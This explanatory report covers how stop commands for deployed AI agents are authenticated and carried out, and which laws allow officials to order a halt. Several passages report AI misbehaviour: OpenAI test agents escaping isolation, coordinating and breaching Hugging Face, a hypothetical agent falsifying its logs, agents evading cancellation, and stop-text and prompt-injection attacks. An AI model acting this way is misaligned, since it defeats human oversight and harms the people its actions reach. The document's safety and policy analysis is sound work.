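# Who may issue stop commands to deployed AI agents, and how such commands can be authenticated

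## What is an external stop command, and what makes one trustworthy?

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as web browsers, file systems, payment accounts and other companies' services. For example, an agent with access to a company's accounts can pay a refund rather than just explain how refunds work. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) defines an agentic system by its technical capacity to plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. An agent is in service once a person or company, called its operator, has put it to real work. The operator is often a different company from the one that trained the underlying model or the one that rents out the computers.

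A stop command is a message or order, sent to an AI agent or whoever runs it, to halt or pause the agent or remove some of its powers. Journalists and legislators mostly write "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a guide for policymakers, uses that phrase for any means of rapidly shutting down processes that seem to be contributing to a harmful event. The shutdown need not be total, and the guide's examples range from blocking a single network address to disconnecting an entire data centre.

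The simplest case is an operator stopping its own agent. Okta, which sells login and access management, offers a kill switch for this. An administrator disables the agent's record and two linked components by hand, and the agent can then obtain no new access tokens. OpenAI wants a faster method. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that the company is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In both cases, whoever gives the order already controls the agent, so the ordinary login is enough to establish their identity.

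An external stop command comes from an outsider, such as a regulator, a court, an emergency service or a victim of the agent's actions. The incident that led OpenAI to overhaul its procedures shows why an outsider might want one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out onto the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, as Perez recounts, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, Hugging Face could defend its own machines but had no one to send a stop command to.

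Besides an address, a stop command needs an issuer, a carrier and an executor. The issuer is the person or body that gives the command. The carrier is the network or intermediary that passes it on, and the whole route from issuer to executor is the stop channel. The executor is the company, program or device that carries out the command. Ji and colleagues call it the "intervention owner" and point out that it may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. Congress in July, would assign two of these roles, making the Secretary of Homeland Security the issuer and a large AI company the executor. The company would have to confirm that it had carried out an order, but the bill sets out no method for checking that the order came from the Secretary.

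### False stops and missed stops

That gap matters because a stop channel can fail in two ways. A false stop is a halt caused by a forged, replayed or unlawful command. A missed stop is a needed halt that doesn't happen because nobody gives a genuine command, the command never arrives, or the executor does not carry it out.

The usual example of an external stop command is the red button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it, and the machine stops at once without any check on who pressed it or why. Every false stop therefore takes effect, and few necessary stops should be missed, but some still are. At Davis station near Boston in February 2026, according to Perez, riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he died ten days later. The Boston transit authority then ran a campaign urging riders to use the buttons. When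 the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Making the button easier to find helps pranksters as well as rescuers. Washington's transit authority had once kept its buttons unpublicized for fear that pranksters would press them and riders would fall, and it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

Text on a web page can work somewhat like an emergency stop button for AI agents. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether such text could halt a malicious agent that read it. Anyone who controls a page can place the text there, and the agent can't tell who wrote it. Without any stop text, a harmless agent finished 79% of its tasks. The text that halted the most malicious runs, 53% of them, cut that figure to under 1%. The text that least disrupted harmless agents let them finish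 48% of their tasks but halted only 6% of malicious runs. A third text struck a better balance, halting half of the malicious runs while harmless agents finished 22% of their tasks, though this was still far below the 79% they finished without stop text. The harmless-agent test used a single model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others, but the trade-off probably does, because an instruction that any agent obeys will stop harmless agents as well as malicious ones.

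Checking the sender is the obvious way to prevent false stops, but every check adds another way for a genuine command to fail. An official may have lost the key, the executor's list of trusted issuers may be out of date, or the service that confirms identities may be offline during the emergency that prompted the stop. Good cryptography works much better than guesswork because it can block nearly all forgeries while rejecting few genuine commands, but it doesn't eliminate either error. How much of one error to accept in order to reduce the other depends on the agent's work. A mistaken halt does little harm if the agent sorts e-mail and a great deal if it balances a power grid.

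Many stops fail for reasons unrelated to the issuer's identity. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026), a proposal by an independent researcher, separates the decision to stop an agent from the command's sending, receipt, application and observed effect. Proof of one stage does not prove the next. An issuer who hears nothing back cannot conclude that the command failed to arrive, because the acknowledgement may have been lost. An executor that applied the command may still not have stopped everything. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lists among its threats an agent that continues after cancellation, an agent that creates other agents just before shutdown, and a network that splits in two. Some designers therefore prefer a lease, a short permission to run that the operator must keep renewing, so that the agent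 stops if no renewal arrives.

### Genuine, authorized, lawful

An executor that receives a stop command must establish whether the message is genuine, whether this sender may give this command to this target, and whether there are lawful grounds for the command. Cryptography settles the first question and helps with the second, but it cannot settle the third.

Authentication means checking that a message comes from the sender it names and that nobody has altered it on the way. Agents left to judge this for themselves have done it badly. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher using the display name of an agent's owner got the agent to comply with a shutdown request, delete its files and reassign administrative access. The agent had refused the same impostor earlier in another conversation, but its suspicion did not carry over. Asking for confirmation helps only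 if the confirmation depends on something an impostor does not control. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) draws attention to two further cases from that study. In one, an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and accepted it from the stranger who had made the request. In the other, two agents that rightly distrusted an e-mail asked a possibly compromised account to confirm its own authenticity.

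Authorization is the check that this sender may give this command to this target. A genuine message from a real official can still fail this check, as when a city's transport office orders a hospital's agent to halt. *The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026), a personal proposal with no formal standing as an internet standard, arranges governments, companies, users and agents in a nested hierarchy and lets each issuer stop only what lies beneath it. A parent could suspend a child's assistant, and a regulator could halt every agent registered in its territory. Software can enforce this rule only after people have decided where everyone belongs in the hierarchy, and the draft's examples show how easily this goes wrong. In one sample command, the US Federal Trade Commission halts an entire company, but the sample hierarchy places that company under New Jersey and the federal government, not under the commission.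 Read literally, the draft's rule would reject the order unless somebody had first delegated the power.

The question of lawful grounds arose in June 2026, over models rather than a single agent. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and the company, unable to sort its users by nationality, withdrew both from everyone. According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Because the dispute was about the government's reasons rather than who had sent the order, a digital signature would not have resolved it.

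Fernandez (2026) acknowledges the same limit in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*. He designed a signed record for human decisions about agents that have already halted, such as whether to let them resume. If a legitimate key-holder signs a malicious decision, the record still passes every check, but the signature keeps the key-holder from plausibly denying the decision later. Under the U.S. Congress bill, too, the argument over grounds would mostly come after the halt. Before ordering a halt, the Secretary would have to determine that a serious incident had occurred. The company could then ask for reconsideration and go to court, but its petition would not suspend the order in the meantime. Cryptography cannot rule out false stops, because an unlawful command counts as one even if its signature is valid.

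### How a receiver checks a message

The message authentication code, or MAC, is the oldest of the common tools. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses a mathematical function to compute a short code from the message and the key, then attaches the code to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the two codes. They will not match if anyone has changed a single character of the message or made the code with a different key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) applies this to agents by giving each user a separate secret key and computing the code from the user's identity, the session, the content, a one-time number and the time. A claim of the owner's approval in the message text is therefore not accepted as proof of that approval.

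A MAC's weakness is that anyone who can check one can also make one. That is tolerable between one user and one gateway, but much less so when a regulator puts the same secret key in every delivery robot in a country. A thief who extracts the key from one robot can forge stop commands to all the others, and the regulator must then replace the key everywhere. Giving each robot its own key limits the damage, but the regulator must then guard a large store of secrets. A court would still have no good evidence that the regulator issued a command, because whoever holds the robot's key could have made it too. TESLA eases the forgery problem for broadcasts by having the sender reveal each secret key only after the messages it protects have arrived.

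A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The issuer signs the stop command with a private key that it never shares. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can use that key to make one. A thief who opens a robot finds only the public key, which the regulator could safely publish.

The receiver still has to know that the public key belongs to the regulator. This is the purpose of a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder, often with limits on the key's use. The receiver must also trust whoever signed the certificate. The bodies, rules and certificates that let strangers trust one another's public keys are called a public key infrastructure, or PKI. In Howlett's draft, an agent's key traces back through its company's key to one held by a government. Such a chain depends heavily on the key at the top, which is one reason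 to use threshold signing, where several key-holders must take part to produce a valid signature.

Keys leak and officials leave their posts, so a PKI also needs revocation, the withdrawal of a key, certificate or access token before it expires. In Fernandez's design, a registry of key-holders records the date of withdrawal. Signatures made before that date stay valid, and the verifier rejects later ones. But news of a revocation takes time to spread, and a receiver cut off from the registry may be using an old list. In *Mandato* (2026), which handles agents' permissions, the checkpoint refuses to let the agent act when its revocation information is too old. Refusal is the cautious choice for a permission, but refusing a stop command leaves the agent running. The designers of a stop channel therefore have to decide in advance whether a receiver with stale information should risk obeying a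 revoked key or ignoring a valid command.

None of this protects against replay, in which someone records a genuine message and resends it when it should no longer count. The message's signature is still valid. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) points out that checking a proof requires no memory, while catching a replay requires the receiver to keep a record of what it has already accepted. Fernandez combines such a record with a limit on a message's age. His verifier caught all nine kinds of tampering and misuse that he tried against 200 freshly signed records. The design does not address stolen keys.

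### One command, field by field

Suppose a national transport regulator wants a company to pause one agent, number 4417, which dispatches delivery robots. A usable command would need at least seven fields.

| Field | In the example | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The transport regulator | A holder of any recognized key can stop agents outside its powers, because the executor cannot tell whose powers to check |
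| Target | Agent 4417 | Somebody can redirect a genuine command to a different agent, or to the whole fleet |
| Action | Pause, and keep all records | Somebody can pass off a mild order as a complete shutdown |
| Time of issue | Monday, 14:00 | Somebody can present an old command as new, or hide that its signing key was no longer valid |
| Expiry | Monday, 20:00 | An order meant for one afternoon remains usable for years |
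| Serial number | 31 | Somebody can send the same command again before it expires, for instance after the regulator has let the agent resume |
| Signature | Made with the regulator's private key | Anyone can write a command from nothing |

The signature has to cover all the other fields together. If it covered only the action, an attacker could keep the genuine signature and change the target. Checking the two time fields depends on the executor having an accurate clock, and an executor whose clock has drifted badly will reject genuine commands.

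"Expiry" can mean either the last moment at which the executor may accept the command or the moment at which the pause ends, so an issuer should specify which it means. A regulator might want a short window for accepting the command but an open-ended pause.

Howlett's published examples name an issuer, a scope, a severity level and a time, and they are signed. They have no serial number, and all but one leave the expiry empty. An executor could still guard against replay by remembering every command it had ever accepted, but little in the message would help. A serial number also helps detect missed stops. If the regulator numbers its commands to each company in order, a company that receives number 31 and then number 33 knows that it has missed one. Abak requires a stable identifier because without one, nobody can reliably match the issuer's record of a command with the executor's.

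The draft's examples also include a short reason, such as "policy violation detected", which the table does not list as a field. The executor's software cannot test whether the reason is true, but a court reviewing the halt could examine it.

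## Where can a stop act on an AI agent, and who is able to carry it out?

A correctly signed command to pause an agent has no effect unless whoever carries it out controls something the agent depends on. A working agent needs a model that picks its next step, a program that carries out that step, logins to other companies' systems, a network connection, chips in a data centre, and electricity. Losing any of these can halt the agent or at least limit what it can do, and they often belong to different companies.

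*AI Kill Switches*, a guide by Feldgoise and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the points where a stop can act "intervention levels." The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model through its normal service, the provider can close the account or block the address. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, companies may have to coordinate several broad stops at once. Before giving an order, the issuer therefore needs to know where the activity is coming from, which method would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that method and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

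| Point of action | Who can act | A narrow stop | A wide stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The company that serves the model | Close one customer's access | Withdraw the model from everyone who uses it |
| Program that runs the agent | The operator, or a company hosting the program | End one task | Shut the program down, with every agent it runs |
| Credentials and tools | The operator's administrators, or the companies whose systems the agent logs in to | Revoke one access token | Suspend a company account, with every agent under it |
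| Network | Internet carriers, cloud companies, data-centre operators | Block one address | Disconnect a whole site, with every service on it |
| Chips and data centre | The data-centre operator or cloud company | Disconnect one chip | Shut the building, with all its customers' work |
| Power supply | The utility or grid operator | Cut off one site | Cut off an area, with its homes and businesses |

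Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, incidents involving agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, while those involving economic or informational harm mostly lacked a person or body with the authority to do so. Judgements about what somebody could have stopped are rough, but these suggest that there would often be no technical means of carrying out a legal power to halt agents.

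### The model service and the program around it

An agent that runs on a rented model needs a reply from the model's provider before every step, so the provider can stop it quickly by refusing to answer. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June 2026 order that led it to withdraw two models from everyone, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Access returned much more slowly, in stages, and the public model was not back worldwide until 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the bypass that worried the government.

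A developer cannot shut down copies of its model that run on other people's machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run it without the developer's help. Developers can also lose control of closed models. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the hardware. The developer therefore could not shut the agent down if it started breaking into hospital computer systems.

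The operator can stop an agent more selectively through the program that surrounds the model, which engineers call a harness. The harness gives the model its task, runs the tools it selects and returns the results. Because every action passes through the harness, the operator can end one task between two steps without affecting the others.

The operator first has to notice that something is wrong. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each, and Axios reports that the monitoring missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in every trial. Those figures come from the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to its present monitoring. They show how a working off-switch can go unused because the operator doesn't detect the problem. In the Brown scenario, the agent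 feeds its operator falsified logs, and the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

### Credentials and tools

Credentials are an attractive place for a stop because an agent without its logins can no longer move money or change files in the accounts those logins opened, though it can still generate text. Two parties can carry out this stop independently. The operator can cut off the agent's supply of access tokens, and the company that receives the tokens can reject them.

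Okta's manual kill switch works on the operator's side. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues the agent's tokens. Neither a policy violation nor strange behaviour by the agent triggers any of these steps. Tokens the agent already holds remain valid until they expire unless the administrator explicitly revokes them, so the delay between the order and the actual stop could be as long as a token's remaining life. Okta advises customers who need a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for staff. It plans automatic triggers but has not released any.

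MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a switch that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. The product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft told Axios that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This is the vendor's own claim, and it can only be true of credentials that the product manages. Agents have already acquired and used logins that their operators didn't know about, as Colgan and colleagues point out, and an administrator cannot revoke an unrecorded login.

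### The network, the chips and the building

A network stop does not need the operator's help, so it is useful when the operator is hostile or cannot be found. A carrier can block one address in moments. The block may also cut off other customers who share that address, and it will not stop an agent that has moved to another address.

Isolating a whole site is harder. Colgan and colleagues set out a six-rung ladder of responses to an AI system out of control. Disconnecting the site with the cloud company's agreement is the second rung, an early and fairly cheap step. Forcing a disconnection is the fifth. The authorities would have to reach the carriers that link networks, the exchanges where those networks meet, and the company that rents out the building, and one overlooked path would keep the agent online. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for such an order as "ill-suited,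 untested, or both". Even after a complete disconnection, the agent would still be running inside the building, though it could no longer reach anyone outside.

The data-centre operator can go further and switch off the machines. If the operator is willing and knows which machines run the agent, this should be quick and could affect little else. But capable systems run across many computers, so there may be no single machine to switch off, and an operator who cannot tell the agent from other customers' work may have to shut down far more than the target. The operator may also be unwilling, unreachable or itself compromised. A court order could compel an unwilling operator, but it takes time. Finding the data centre is also a problem. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so a rogue agent could run at many more sites, which are smaller and less conspicuous than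 those that train the largest models.

### Cutting the electricity

Colgan and colleagues examined whether US officials could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity, as people sceptical about runaway AI often suggest. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly.

The paper considers a moderately dangerous agent running on identified hardware after gentler stops have failed. It leaves aside a civilizational emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. The gentler stops might fail because the developer refuses to act for commercial or legal reasons, because it has lost the ability to act, because the agent has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because people cannot agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable agent could try to bring about all four by deceiving or coercing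 the people in charge, so treating them as independent would understate the need for the power switch.

The paper identifies five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of locating the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules were not written for industrial sites that must be disconnected urgently, or for computing facilities whose activity endangers people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere.

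Backup power is a more basic obstacle, because data centres are built to keep running when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup supplies kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In February 2025, about 40 data centres in Virginia switched to backup power together when a high-voltage line malfunctioned, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in MishTalk's *A New Threat to the Grid*. They had been drawing enough electricity for more than a million homes.

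ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes a line failure outside Washington after which 3.1 gigawatts of data-centre demand left the grid in about 30 seconds. The computers kept running, but lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago and the grid operator had to act quickly to keep the system stable. Cutting off one building would be a far smaller shock, but an order to cut off many large sites at once could disrupt the public's electricity before it stopped any agents.

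Some sites will barely depend on a utility. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, plan to use on-site generation as their main supply. In July 2026 a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators instead. At such a site, only the company that runs the generators can practically carry out a stop, so the stop depends on that company's cooperation or a court's power to compel it.

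Colgan and colleagues reach much the same conclusion for the grid as a whole. If firms will not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts, and cutting grid power is "at best a weak backstop". The paper covers only US authority and assumes the agent cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere. If the agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, even a flawless power cut will probably come too late.

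### How the attack on Hugging Face stopped

During the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, two companies carried out stops at several of these levels, at first without knowing they were dealing with the same agents. OpenAI had passed up an earlier opportunity. According to its technical report on the incident, an alarm on 27 June led responders to an evaluation whose agents were misusing an internal software service, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked that service out. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and within a day agents had regained access to the internet.

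The agents reached Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They were among roughly 1,200 that had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. An outsider could not have stopped the whole group by naming a single agent.

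Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company secured its own systems rather than trying to stop the agents themselves. Its staff closed the way in, removed the intruder's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They could do all of this without knowing who was behind the attack. When the company published its account on 16 July, it still could not say which model had powered the agents, or whether that model was a hosted service or an open-weight model on private machines. Whether the model was hosted mattered for stopping the agents beyond Hugging Face's systems, because a provider can cut off a hosted model, but a privately run one may have no provider able to do so.

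It is not entirely clear how much Hugging Face did to end the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote that Hugging Face's security team and AI agents had detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's infrastructure before the two companies made contact. Wijk and colleagues found that the attacking agents' activity also wound down after many of their runs ended early on 12 July. Two batches with different start times had cut off together, and the investigators did not know why. Other agents were still copying private code on 13 July, so the cut-off cannot fully explain why the attack ended. Hugging Face's measures clearly protected its systems, but the attack was already shrinking, so the same measures might not protect another victim from a full-strength attack.

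A provider that halts suspicious activity without knowing who is behind it can halt the victim's response as well as the attack. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware.

OpenAI did not know that it was responsible for the breach when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its data had been affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later, and in that time the agents gained further control of OpenAI's infrastructure. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the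 agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so because the credentials had been used in the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered through this request that it was the source of the attack.

Shutting everything down took longer still. OpenAI blocked new launches of the evaluation on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of experimental models behind most of the attack. On 29 July OpenAI found another version from the same family still running, even though it had been searching its own computers and had every reason to be thorough. A regulator that had ordered the shutdown and accepted the 23 July report would have believed for six days that the stop was complete.

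OpenAI has since changed its default and now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. It is also building tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or type of task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These changes would help OpenAI stop agents faster, but the process starts with the company's own monitors and employees and would not give the next victim a way to issue a stop.

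### Stopping an agent with text

A victim who cannot find the operator may still control pages the agent reads. Placing stop text on those pages requires no access to the model, the program or the machines. Lee and colleagues built KILLBENCH, the benchmark behind the earlier figures on stop text, to measure how well a stop can work through this route alone.

The benchmark has 550 malicious requests, covering eight kinds of harm such as harassment, misinformation and the collection of personal data, and 250 legitimate tasks for comparison. The researchers tested four kinds of agent. The first was an ordinary agent that reads text, the second also processes images of the pages, and the third was told in advance to ignore any stop text. Each of these ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. The fourth ran on a version of Alibaba's Qwen model without its safety training. The stop texts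 included a direct command, a legal warning, and strings and passages tuned by an algorithm.

In every run, the text was on the second page the agent opened, so that any agent still working would see it. On the real internet, an agent might never visit the page, or its software might trim the text. The results are therefore an upper limit on how often such a stop would work.

Some agents refuse a malicious request before they meet the text at all, and counting those runs as failures would make the text look weaker than it is. The main score removes them. It divides the share of runs that halt immediately on reading the text by the share that got far enough to read it:

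*halt rate among agents that saw the text = immediate halts ÷ (1 − early refusals)*

If 20 of 100 agents refuse at the start and 40 halt when they read the text, the score is 40 of the remaining 80, or 50%. Agents that stop only after doing part of the harm do not count as successes.

A second measure divides the drop in the share of legitimate tasks completed by the share of malicious runs halted, so a lower ratio is better. The text that halted the most malicious runs lowered legitimate task completion by roughly 1.5 percentage points for each percentage point of malicious runs halted. The better-balanced text had a ratio of about 1.1. The text that disrupted legitimate agents least halted so few malicious runs that its ratio was about 5, the worst of the three.

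Lee and colleagues also found that success depended heavily on which model the agent used. A malicious operator can choose the model, so a stop text that works on popular products may fail against the agents that most need stopping.

Such text is an unauthenticated stop channel, because it has the same effect on the model whoever wrote it. A shop could use it to keep out a rival's price-checking agent, and a vandal could halt an agent booking a medical appointment. Attackers also use this channel for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a page or e-mail redirect an agent to do harm. Developers are trying to teach models to ignore instructions in pages and e-mails, and the more they succeed, the less effective a victim's stop text will be.

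Adding a digital signature to the text would not solve the problem, because something still has to check the signature and enforce the result. The natural place to do that is the program around the model, but this program belongs to the operator. An honest operator could install the check, but nothing would stop a malicious one from leaving it out. Plain text can reach an agent even if its operator refuses to cooperate, but only because nothing along the way checks who sent it.

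## Who has the legal power to order an AI system stopped?

If an operator refuses to halt its agent, somebody may have to compel it by law. Some laws require companies to build and maintain a working off-switch for their AI systems, while others let an official or a judge order a company to use one. An official who has the power to order a stop may find that the company never built a switch. If the law requires a switch but gives nobody the power to order its use, the company decides for itself when to use it.

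### Laws already on the books

Few countries have put the two together. This is how four of the main regimes stood in December 2026:

| Law | Duty to be able to stop | Power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers of high-risk systems must build in a stop button, from December 2027 at the earliest | National authorities can order a system off the market, and the European Commission can do the same to a general-purpose model |
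| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | None, though a minister may recommend an emergency shutdown function | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) and human-like AI (2026) | No general duty, though providers must halt illegal output and act on major security threats | Regulators can suspend a service, mostly after the provider refuses to correct a problem |
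| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | No duty to build a switch, though companies must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | State agencies can require suspension or recall after a serious incident |

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to give its human overseers a "stop" button, or a similar procedure, that halts the system in a safe state. "High-risk" covers a list of sensitive uses (Annex III) and products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I), so an agent in neither group needs no button. Under Article 20, a supplier whose system breaks the rules must correct it, if necessary by disabling or recalling it. Article 26(5) requires a company using a high-risk system to suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and to inform the supplier and the authorities. All three articles leave the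 decision with a company or its staff, and Perez points out that no public authority may press the button.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were running late. The amended *Article 113* now starts them on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

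The public powers, by contrast, have applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 79, a national market-surveillance authority must order the operator of a non-compliant system to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days. If the operator fails to act, the authority must itself restrict or withdraw the system. Once the Commission finds such a measure justified, Article 81 requires every member state to act against the system. Under Article 82, the authority can also require an operator to remove the risk from a high-risk system that is dangerous despite following all the rules, but other member states need not do the same.

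These powers extend to systems already in use, because the Act defines "recall" to include disabling them. The deadline of fifteen working days, though reasonable for a faulty appliance, is very long for an agent that is taking money from bank accounts. Authorities also have little to enforce for now, because the rules on which systems count as high-risk are among those postponed. To act today, an authority would have to rely on other parts of the Act, such as its list of banned practices.

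Article 93 gives the Commission a separate power over general-purpose models, the large models on which many companies build their products. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a bigger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisory body, among the changes made in July. But Article 93 is a poor way to stop one delivery company's dispatch agent, because it limits the supply of the underlying model to everyone.

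South Korea's shutdown provision, which dates from 2020, is much closer to a true stop command. The head of a central administrative agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. Since nobody has to build a shutdown function in advance, lacking one might well count as good cause. Another problem is that many agencies could issue the request, including some the company has never dealt with, and the Act does not define which bodies count as central administrative agencies. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds only a power to order an operator to end a violation after an investigation, along with funding for research into how the 2020 shutdown might work.

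China's AI rules grew out of its control of information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it and correct the model. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, regulators can suspend the service. Several departments have this power, under five different statutes. The 2026 rules for human-like AI, such as chatbot companions, go further by requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Few laws deal with evidence after a halt.

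Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the national law that divides responsibility most completely. It lets state agencies step in before a company fails. During a transitional period, they can also suspend older systems they judge likely to cause serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

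### The American order of 12 June

No AI law in the United States gives an official the power to halt a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The report may go to the police or another public safety agency, but neither law gives the recipient the authority to stop the model. California's AI Transparency Act does mandate a limited stop. If a business customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, though the system can keep running for other customers.

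President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 in June 2026. The order sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to powerful models, and the section creating the scheme disclaims any power to require a licence before release. In September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends controls and audits but has no stop provision. Trump nevertheless told the public that we "always have something to stop them," which Axios took as a hint at kill switches.

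In June the government relied on export-control law. Anthropic had released its newest model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies through a programme run with the government. Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, was the same model with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national-security authorities, issued an order barring all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from access to both.

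The department never published the directive or said which legal provision it relied on. Public knowledge of its wording comes mainly from Anthropic's statement and press reports. As a stop command, the order had a clear issuer and a clear target, but the executor could not limit the stop to the scope ordered, so Americans lost access to the models along with foreigners.

Anthropic objected, among other things, that other public models had comparable abilities. If so, the withdrawal would have done little to keep those abilities out of dangerous hands. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and checked Anthropic's new filter before Fable returned to the public. Perez remarks that no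 statute required this staged reopening, a step that current laws on stopping AI almost entirely omit.

*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare that the United States has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national-security asset but no coherent framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. The executive order signed a week earlier supplied no basis for the directive, and none of the officials it assigned AI security tasks was involved. That month, OpenAI also delayed a model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. It did so under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary.

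### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the June episode when they introduced the bill on 23 July, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The bill would create both a duty and a power. California's legislature had earlier passed a bill with a similar duty, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model and its derivatives. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

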